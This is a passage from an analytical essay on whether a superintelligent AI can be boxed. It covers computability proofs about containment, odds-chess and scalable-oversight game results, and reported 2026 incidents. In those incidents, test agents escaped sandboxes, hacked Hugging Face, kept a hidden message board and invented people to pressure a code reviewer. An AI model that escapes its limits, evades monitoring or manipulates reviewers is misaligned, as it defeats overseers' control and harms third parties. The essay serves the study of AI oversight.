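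They favour alignment over boxing because they think alignment could work in principle, but Yudkowsky is hardly optimistic that it will in practice. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls an ostensibly joking post from April Fool's Day 2022 in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard".

### Prisons and the people who write the rules

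Prisons hold plenty of people who are cleverer than their guards, which is evidence against the view that the smarter side always wins. A wall doesn't have to be intelligent to hold someone, and several ordinary guards can watch one brilliant prisoner.

But the gap in ability between a prisoner and a guard is small compared with the gap between a superintelligence and its human overseers. Guards know roughly what a human being can do. Prison builders have also learned from centuries of escapes, which were tolerable because the police can usually catch one escaped person. The builders of the first box for a superintelligence would have no such history to learn from. They would also want to use the system's advice, whereas nobody runs a prison to get advice from the inmates. Regularly acting on a prisoner's advice would create a security risk that walls couldn't remove. Prisons are decent evidence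 that a box can hold a system slightly smarter than its overseers, which is useful for early systems, but they tell us little about containing a much smarter one.

A stronger objection is that the weaker side sets the rules. A beginner can beat a chess grandmaster if the beginner may first remove all the grandmaster's pieces except the king. Overseers have a similar advantage because they choose the AI's hardware and decide what it may learn. They can also wipe its memory or test a copy of it in a fake situation. The box experiments gave the gatekeeper almost none of these powers, which is another reason not to generalise from those experiments.

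An AI faces the rules as implemented, which may differ from the rules as written. The Mario-playing AGI in Babcock and colleagues' example breaks no rule that its software enforces, but finds that the software permits more than the designers thought. Overseers also have to keep following their own rules when these become burdensome.

Even so, this objection is directly relevant to whether a box would hold, and it seems partly right. If the rules are few and strict, and the builders implement them correctly, a large intelligence gap may not matter much, just as it doesn't matter in tic-tac-toe. But those conditions are easiest to meet in the least useful boxes.

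### Viruses, tigers and the limits of physics

LeCun has attacked the assumption that greater intelligence wins. In an interview reported in City AM's *Phew! Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, he observed that a tiger, a shark or a virus can kill a human despite the human's superior intelligence. He was arguing that a second AI could destroy a dangerous one, but the comparison also suggests that intelligence doesn't remove physical limits. However intelligent a system is, it needs energy and hardware, and it can't send a message where no physical route exists.

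All of this is true, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept the part that matters for boxes when they say that a buried computer would be safe. They dispute whether physics still protects people after somebody opens a channel to use the machine, because no law of nature stops Alice from building what the AI describes.

The animal examples support LeCun's side less than they first appear to, because they show that the less intelligent side can win a particular fight, while containment requires it to keep winning. A virus can kill a person, but it can't keep one in a room and make them work. People keep tigers in cages, even though tigers sometimes kill people. Humans as a group also wiped out smallpox once they had enough time and knowledge.

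LeCun is right that other advantages count besides intelligence, but people may not keep those advantages. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers AIs that are no smarter than humans. Using an earlier forecast of computing costs, he estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more. He thinks that if that many AIs coordinated, they could probably find somewhere safe from shutdown and then overpower humanity.

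The estimate is rough, and it concerns AIs already deployed throughout the economy. The balance is different inside a box, because the overseers decide how many copies run and on what hardware. If intelligence isn't everything, overseers should keep control of the other advantages. A company that gives its AI money, copies and an internet connection is handing over the advantages that LeCun's argument relies on.

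### The drive to dominate

In the same interview, LeCun said that people wrongly expect intelligent machines to want power because the only intelligence they know is human. He called the will to dominate "a very human one", and said that only certain humans have it. Entrepreneur has since reported that he expects people to build superintelligence gradually, so that its only aim is to carry out the tasks they give it. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes him describing "objective-driven" systems, which are built so that they must pursue the goals people give them and obey safety guardrails.

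He is right that intelligence and ambition are different things, which is much the same idea as the orthogonality thesis. But the coffee robot had a reason to disable its human without wanting to dominate anyone. Similarly, an AI would have a reason to leave a box if it had any goal that would be easier to achieve outside.

LeCun could answer that a guardrail would rule this out, and perhaps one day it will, but that wouldn't be evidence that boxes work. People want a box in case the designers have made a mistake about the AI's goals. LeCun's answer assumes they haven't, so it doesn't help us predict what would happen if they had.

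### The mother and the baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that any smart AI would quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He said the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother and her baby (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He wants developers to give AIs something like maternal instincts, so that they care about people even after they become much smarter.

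The example shows that a huge gap in ability needn't lead to disaster, but a baby doesn't contain its mother. It can't restrict or stop her, and she constantly overrules it for its own good. It gets what it needs because she already cares about it. In Bostrom's terms, this is an extreme form of motivation selection, since the weaker party has no capability control.

*Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity*, published by eWeek, reports that Hinton said in the same talk that AI systems would find ways around human efforts to subdue them, so he wasn't offering the comparison as a defence of boxes. A TechCentral.ie column that criticises the metaphor as sexist quotes him as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". An AI that nobody can fire is the opposite of a contained one, and it would be safe only if the developers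 got its instincts right. Hinton acknowledged, as Entrepreneur reported, that he didn't know how to do that technically.

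## Has containment been proved impossible?

The best-known case for the stronger claim is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It proves that a certain kind of perfect safety checker can't exist. The Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, announced the result under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. The headline goes well beyond the theorem, which is about sorting programs into harmful and harmless ones and doesn't cover physical barriers, network connections or gatekeepers.

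The proof depends on a much older result of Alan Turing's about programs that never finish.

### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. A program that counts down from 10 and stops at 0 halts, while one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 until it reaches 0 runs forever. For other programs, it's harder to tell. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 in order and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false.

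The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any other program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the other program would halt. Just running the other program can show that it halts, but can't show that it never will, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

In 1936, Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program H could. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own code. Contrary loops forever if H's answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H's answer says it will do. H's answer is wrong in either case, so H can't exist.

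*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up her own book's entry and does the opposite.

Questions like this are undecidable, meaning no single program can answer them correctly for every input. Some cases, such as the countdown, are still easy.

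### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence with program R and input D, where D may be as complicated as the state of the world. A perfect checker would be a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. A second procedure would then block R if the result was "true" and otherwise let it run. Harm would have to run in isolation so that the test itself hurt nobody.

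The proof that no such checker exists takes four steps:

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is right about every program and every input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then runs a short routine that is certain to harm people.
3. If T halts on I, HaltHarm reaches the second part and harms people. If T never halts, HaltHarm never gets that far and harms nobody.
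4. Harm therefore returns "true" for HaltHarm exactly when T halts on I. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Classifying HaltHarm correctly settles whether T halts, so nobody has to run it. If T is the program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, HaltHarm is dangerous only if the conjecture is false. A perfect safety inspector would therefore have to be able to settle any question of this kind in number theory.

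Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the superintelligence could simulate any program on any input and has at least one way of harming people. Predicting whether it will do harm is then at least as hard as classifying every version of HaltHarm. They conclude that containment is "incomputable". Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, explained in the Max Planck Society announcement that, in practice, people watching the checker wouldn't know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the checker "unusable".

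They also concluded that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived. They argue that this follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on which output a program gives for each input. Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of this kind. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, traces the argument about harm back to the same theorem.

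Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes this use of Rice's theorem. Two programs can give identical answers at very different speeds, and Fox thinks people would have judged ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to reply. If speed is part of intelligence, intelligence doesn't depend on outputs alone and the theorem doesn't apply. Fox argues that containment doesn't depend on outputs alone either, because a machine could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give a harmless answer, and anyone watching the memory would still learn the secret.

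Fox seems right that neither result follows from Rice's theorem if we define the terms his way. But that doesn't show that a perfect test exists, and the four-step proof about harm is unaffected because it doesn't use Rice's theorem. Fox still expects containment to be undecidable, partly because gatekeepers have lost AI-box games. This is odd evidence, since a gatekeeper's change of mind has no bearing on what programs can compute.

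### What the theorem covers

The theorem shows that no single procedure can always finish and correctly sort every combination of program and input into harmful and harmless. It leaves open whether any particular AI can be contained, and even whether it is hard to classify.

The larger conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". By that definition, a computer buried under concrete is not contained, because the concrete also stops it from doing harmless things. Most people who want a box would accept one that is sometimes too strict. The researchers may have noticed this problem. The 2016 preprint of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* has the same proof and describes containment as impossible in principle, while the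 2021 version describes "total containment" that way.

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence either. T can be a very stupid program, and the same reasoning applies to properties that have nothing to do with danger. *design implement and verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the argument "proves too much" and gives the example of a program for adding two numbers, *a* and *b*. The adding program first runs another program, T, for *a* steps. If T has halted by then, the adding program returns *a* + *b* − 1. Otherwise it returns the correct sum. It always adds correctly only if T never halts, so no procedure can identify every program that adds. People nevertheless write programs that add, and can prove that they work. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* makes the same comparison with calculators.

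Other kinds of software checking have the same limit. *Rice's Theorem*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that no fully general procedure can check whether code is free of bugs. Yampolskiy notes that the limit also rules out perfect detection of viruses and other malicious software. Antivirus programs are still useful, though they miss some viruses and raise some false alarms.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to finding "busy beavers". A busy beaver is the simple machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. No program can identify the busy beaver for every number of states. Nobody had settled the five-state case when they wrote, but an online collaboration did so in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. Undecidability didn't prevent that, but it does mean that the difficulty grows without limit as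 the machines get more complicated, which is a reason for caution about checking a very large AI.

They also accept that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate as small as we like but never zero. The type of error matters a lot. A checker that wrongly passes one harmful program in a million would be reassuring if programs arrived at random, but much less so if a superintelligence were looking for the exception. Wrongly blocking one harmless program in a million would hardly matter. The theorem does not rule out a checker that blocks some harmless programs but never passes a harmful one.

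Some later writers still draw the larger conclusion. Sawsan Haider defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements. Haider argues that several results together prove containment impossible, including the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem (that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it). In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) use the same two results to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. This may well be true, but overseers can sometimes prevent an action without predicting it.

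### A container that blocks when in doubt

A container can stop every harmful program by blocking any program it can't prove safe. Suppose an AI writes programs to control a water heater, and the only harm to prevent is the water going above 80 °C. The water starts at 20 °C, and each heating step adds 2 °C. Before a program runs, the container simulates it and allows it only if the simulation finishes within 1,000 steps and the water never goes above 80 °C.

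| Program | Is it safe? | Container's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Heat for 10 steps, then stop | Yes, the water reaches 40 °C | Allow |
| Heat for 50 steps, then stop | No, the water passes 80 °C at step 31 | Block |
| Wait for 5,000 steps, heat for 10, then stop | Yes, the water reaches 40 °C | Block, because time runs out |
| Search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, then heat for 50 steps | Only if the search never reaches one | Block, because time runs out |

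The last program is a version of HaltHarm, and the container handles it without using any facts about prime numbers. The container always decides within 1,000 steps, so it avoids Rahwan's problem of an endless analysis. It never allows an unsafe program as long as the simulation matches the real heater. It wrongly blocks only the third program.

Raising the limit to 10,000 steps would let that program through, and a better container could prove it safe without simulating all the waiting. But no improvement can remove the problem entirely. A container that handles arbitrary programs, always finishes and never passes a harmful one must block infinitely many harmless ones. If it blocked only finitely many, adding a list of those exceptions would turn it into the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. Even so, it might allow every program people actually want. Whether it does depends on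 the job and can't be determined from the theorem.

Overseers can also work without predicting what a program will do. A thermostat that cuts the power at 80 °C makes all four programs safe, whatever their code. Melo and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for an AI's answers. A second program, which they call a judge, accepts or rejects each answer, and the system replaces any rejected answer with a harmless default. This works for any AI that always finishes running, provided that the judge's standard is right.

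*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) considers a scheme in which the AI must prove that each action is safe before taking it. The proofs are quick to check, but the scheme can block many safe actions, because the AI can't take an action if its proof would be more complicated than the checker allows. A superintelligence might do better under this rule than a weaker AI, because it would be better at finding short proofs. Its intelligence needn't be a threat here, because the proofs can be checked without trusting the AI, just as Alice could safely accept two prime factors and multiply them herself.

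### Yampolskiy's wider case

In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Stuart Russell argues that people get to design the intelligent machine they need to control. If it arrived as a finished black box, he writes, "we would be toast." Yampolskiy accepts that Russell is correct in theory and that Rice's theorem covers only arbitrary programs.

But he thinks that people will probably end up with an arbitrary AI anyway. He observed that a leading machine-learning conference might attract 10,000 people while its safety workshop attracted at most 100, or about 1%. If safety researchers are ten times as productive as everyone else, they have about a 9% chance of building the first AGI. That leaves a 91% chance that its makers won't have designed it for safety from the start.

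Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who will build an AGI. Even if the 91% were right, an AI built by people who didn't prioritise safety would not be an arbitrary program in the mathematical sense. The theorem guarantees that any checker fails on some program, but a careless company might never build that program. Overseers who receive an AI they don't understand can also refuse to run it, or run it only behind a container that blocks anything it can't confirm is safe. Yampolskiy's estimate is more useful as a complaint about how few people were working on safe designs in 2020.

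Undecidability is only one part of his argument that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
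- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do them good.

Yampolskiy argues that explicit control fails because an AI can't obey the order "Disobey!" without disobeying. Delegated control leaves people with no say. The other two kinds of control give up some control for some safety and guarantee neither. He concludes that an AI can protect people or respect their wishes, but not both.

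The paradox is a weak argument, because overseers lose nothing by never giving that order. The trade-off is more serious, since an AI that overrides its owner's bad orders is partly outside the owner's control. But this is mostly a problem with AIs that act for people in the world. A box requires much less of the AI inside it, because overseers have to limit what comes out and be able to stop the machine, and neither depends on the AI's obedience.

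He also cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. People can't model a superintelligence, so he infers that they can't control one. His argument might rule out steering its every move, but not cruder restrictions such as walls.

### AIs that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check every possible AI, and propose building only AIs that people can check. They would start from a small set of components with proven properties, most importantly halting, and combine them in ways that preserve those properties.

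A basic neural network always halts, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as additions and multiplications. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, which could in principle all be tested. Whether the network always gives acceptable answers is therefore decidable, but finding out may not be practical. Melo and colleagues suggest aiming for a search of about 2^80 cases rather than 2^1,000,000. Even the smaller search would take a million machines about 38 years if each checked a billion cases a second. For some networks, quicker methods divide the inputs into regions where the network behaves simply and check each region as a whole.

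A language model stops after a set number of words, but an AI agent runs the model repeatedly, using each output to decide what to do next, so the agent can go on forever even if every run halts. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest a penalty that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward. The counter looks like the better safeguard, since it doesn't depend on the AI having the goals its designers intended.

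They acknowledge that a program that halts isn't necessarily safe. The harmful routine in HaltHarm halts. An agent limited to 1,000 steps could do something terrible in the first ten, or start another program elsewhere that outlasts it. The limit helps because it turns an undecidable question into a decidable one, but people still have to answer it.

Gumbau Mezquita thinks this only moves the problem. He agrees that a program can check any one fixed, finite system, although the check may take too much computation to finish, as searching every possible game of chess would. But a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 implies that no program can decide whether a safety property holds across all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AGI needs this broader guarantee because it may rewrite itself into a different system. He also proves that no general procedure can determine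 in advance whether a safe system will remain safe after it next modifies itself.

These results have the same gap as the original proof. Overseers can hold each change until they have proved the new version safe, and reject it if they can't, so they don't need a guarantee for every system an AI might turn itself into. Gumbau Mezquita describes a scheme much like this and lists its drawbacks, including long delays while the system stands idle. He concludes that only a narrow AI could ever have a permanent safety certificate. But he counts a system as narrow once the function it computes stops changing, so a fixed model that could do almost any human job would count as narrow.

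### What a proof would have to assume

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. As Melo and colleagues describe the proposal, it would combine components with proven safety properties and hardware that meets the same requirements. Even a correct proof would apply only to a mathematical description of the machine, so people would still have to make sure that the real machine matched it.

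The water heater shows how this can go wrong. A program that heats for 25 steps reaches 70 °C in the simulation, so the container allows it. If somebody later fits a stronger element that adds 3 °C per step, the same program takes the water to 95 °C, because the proof is valid only for the old heater. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some of his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." For an AI, the description would have to cover memory errors, radio signals from the circuits, technicians who plug in a cable, and leaks from the computation itself, like Fox's example of a secret that a machine writes and erases.

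Harm is even harder to describe than hardware. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that there is a fact about whether a program harms people, which is reasonable in an impossibility proof, but anyone building a container has to write that fact down as a test. Melo and colleagues assume that such a test exists and acknowledge that defining it would be the main difficulty in practice. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insults, lies and trespassing count as harm, and how likely a harm must be before it counts. Almost any action could hurt somebody, so a container that required proof that no harm would ever follow would block almost everything.

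Proofs look much more promising for narrow facts about the machine, such as that it stops after a million steps or sends data through only one port. Engineers can state these precisely and test whether the hardware matches the description. A box with a few such guarantees would be considerably better than one without them, and computability theory doesn't rule it out. But a proof that an oracle can send only text to Alice wouldn't cover what she builds after reading it.

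## What does the evidence show about weaker overseers?

We have to measure how often a weaker overseer would lose to a smarter AI, because computability theory can't predict it. Games are a good place to start because they have clear winners and existing rating systems measure the skill gap between players.

### What a 400-point gap means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when the player loses. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher, a player's expected score is

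expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Opponent's lead in rating points | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% |

Each additional 400-point gap in Elo rating multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten. If containment were a fair contest, the overseers would usually lose even if they were only modestly weaker than the AI.

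But the overseers set the rules, so they don't have to make the contest fair. They can give themselves a head start, which must be large enough to make up for the gap in skill. Chess players can test how large by playing at odds, where the stronger side removes one or more of its own pieces before the game.

### Chess without a rook

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that is far stronger than any human when it has all its pieces. On 29 November 2025, a group of strong players at a Jerusalem chess club played it for prize money, and in most games Leela started without a rook. The humans each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed, in which a whole game takes a few minutes.

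Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook against human players, won 18 of 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to an advantage of about 155 points. The humans' average rating was 2,166, so Leela played like a master rated about 2,321. Another chess program scored every human win at 97% accuracy or higher, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%.

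Leela does even better when its opponents have to hurry. In blitz games that it started without a rook, against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players alive, lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5, according to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. In March 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over a series of blitz games in which Leela played without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong won by 20 to 14, according to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

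A head start can offset a gap in skill, but it has to be surprisingly big for strong human chess players. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even against its engine in a long game if the engine started without a rook. If the engine started without a knight instead, the player would need a rating of about 2,600, the level of a strong grandmaster.

Breaking even would be a terrible result for a gatekeeper. To hold Leela to an expected score of 0.1%, a player would need a rating 1,200 points above the break-even level, or about 3,600 at rook odds. No human has come close to that rating. The overseers' only realistic option is a much larger head start.

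Overseers can also slow an AI down to give themselves more time to think, an advantage that the prisoner has in Vinge's locked house. Leela performed at about 2,909 in blitz and 2,321 in the long games, so extra thinking time seems to have been worth nearly 600 points to the humans. The comparison is rough because the opponents were different, but it suggests that overseers would gain a lot by making an AI wait while they think.

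A handicap that is large enough for one program may be too small for its successor. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*, wrote that the best result in official knight-odds matches against grandmasters at this time limit belonged to an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, which had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10. Leela's developers then trained networks to play with missing pieces, and a year later Leela was beating elite players at blitz while playing without a rook.

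Chess leaves out much of what makes containment hard. Both players can see the whole board and know every legal move. Leela can't persuade its opponent to resign, copy itself elsewhere or restore its missing rook. The human player can also benefit from the game without following Leela's advice, whereas Alice has to follow her boxed AI's advice to get any benefit from it.

The chess comparison also leaves out some of the overseers' best options. A chess player can't pause the game to read Leela's plans or rehearse against a copy of it. A draw also counts as only half a success in chess, while a stalemate that keeps the AI in the box would be a full success for an overseer. The humans in Jerusalem avoided defeat in 13 of the 31 rook-odds games, or 42%, which is higher than their score of 29% but still far too low for containing an AI.

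### Four games between AIs

Games designed to resemble oversight fill some of these gaps. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play against each other, with one side trying to get past oversight and the other trying to prevent that. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, as a measure of general ability.

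"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that a model's skill at a particular game depends on its general ability in three stages. Below some level, the model can't play at all. Above it, skill rises steadily with general ability until the model plays perfectly, after which more intelligence makes no difference. The paper found this pattern in Nim, a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Ideally, a box would be like Nim or tic-tac-toe, so that beyond some point more intelligence wouldn't help an AI escape.

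The four oversight games were harder. In Mafia, five villagers try to vote out one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is right. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden fault in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI at a fictional company from escaping, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

| Game | How results changed with general ability | Estimated overseer success at a 400-point gap |
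|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improved, escaping AIs barely did | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in Debate, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. In the other three games, the overseer loses at least 86% of the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that the target under US rules for severe damage to a reactor core is less than one case in 10,000 years of operation.

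The middle column is more encouraging. In three of the four games, greater intelligence helped overseers more than it helped their opponents. Even in Backdoor Code, smarter attackers were more likely to produce a working fault but no better at hiding it. This suggests that some kinds of oversight favour the defender, and that developers can look for more of them. But this is little use to an overseer already 400 points behind, because it lacks the intelligence it would need to benefit.

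### A chain of overseers

The percentages in the table are predictions, not counts of games won. Engels and colleagues fitted a line to the results for each role and used the lines to model a chain of overseers. In this chain, a trusted AI checks a slightly smarter one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the overseers the best chance, so the percentages are the best that the model allows.

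Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, and the final AI is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. For simplicity, suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role.

| Number of steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
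|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here. Smaller steps are individually safer, but beyond some point the extra chances to fail outweigh the gain.

Without the 400-point advantage, using a chain lowers the chance of success. A single step across the 800-point gap succeeds about 1% of the time, and two steps of 400 points succeed about 0.8% of the time. Engels and colleagues also found in their model that one step is best when an overseer has no advantage over an equally capable opponent. So chains of overseers, which some researchers propose as a remedy for the intelligence gap, depend on somebody first finding a form of oversight that favours the overseer.

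The risk also recurs if people have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the cumulative risk as a half-life, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. The half-life is about 6.6 rounds if each round carries a 10% risk of permanent failure, and about 69 rounds if the risk is 1%.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact rates.

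The models misbehaved only because their instructions told them to, and telling a story about an escape is very different from carrying one out. Engels and colleagues note that the hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans, and that real debaters might cooperate to fool the judge. They also assume in their calculation that skill never levels off, which would be too pessimistic for a box with few, simple rules. The more robust finding is that the effect of a given gap depends heavily on the game, so a developer can't infer how safe a box is from a general measure of intelligence.

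### What the agents reached in 2026

Nobody has Elo ratings for a security team and the models it guards, but in 2026 several real boxes failed.

The largest failure began with a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. The company ran its agents in separate sandboxes without internet access, where they could install software only through a service on OpenAI's internal network. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's customer data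 and products were unaffected.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety organisation Redwood Research investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised message board that Suleyman cited. Roughly 700 had directly attacked Hugging Face, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The true totals may be higher, because OpenAI had asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

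The agents were trying to pass a test, like the Mario player that leaves its game to look for a higher score. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but kept attacking because they thought the grading program would also check how they had found it. The program didn't check this, so days of hacking added nothing to their scores.

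*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during the company's own hacking tests. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. They were simpler than OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

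The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox, and it found no resulting harm.

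One of those agents tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented several people to pressure the human reviewer into approving it. The reviewer refused. This is a better test of a gatekeeper than most AI-box games, because the reviewer was doing a real job and hadn't agreed to play a game. But it is a single case, and the reviewer could examine the code without needing anything from the agent.

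METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI disclosed two further cases on 4 August, and in one of them a model broke into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

### How long it took to notice

| Incident | First known activity | Detection |
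|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board | 12 May | A team saw some activity in late May; a wider investigation began on 19 July |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 10 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August |
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July |

AISI was the quickest. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents had already been acting outside their limits for three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time.

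At OpenAI, the agents carried on after people saw warning signs. The team that noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in May didn't get that information to the leaders who handled a security incident in early July. Those leaders had the damaged service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. The earlier formula for the chance of escape assumed that overseers who notice a failed attempt shut the system down for good, whereas OpenAI's staff restarted the tests after noticing successful attempts.

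OpenAI already used other AI models to check its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't turned this monitoring on for these tests. It later estimated that the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

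Anthropic's fourth case shows how hard it is to be sure that a search is complete. The company's first review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and it found them only while collecting material for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for review by its own model, Claude, which found nothing else as serious. This suggests that such incidents were rare, but the result depends on one of the company's models recognising misbehaviour by the others.

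The victims did no better in most of these cases. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. The exception was Hugging Face, whose security team and AI agents detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew where it came from. This is some evidence that a defender can catch a more capable attacker, even if only after the attacker has got in.

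### Bad configuration or a deeper problem?

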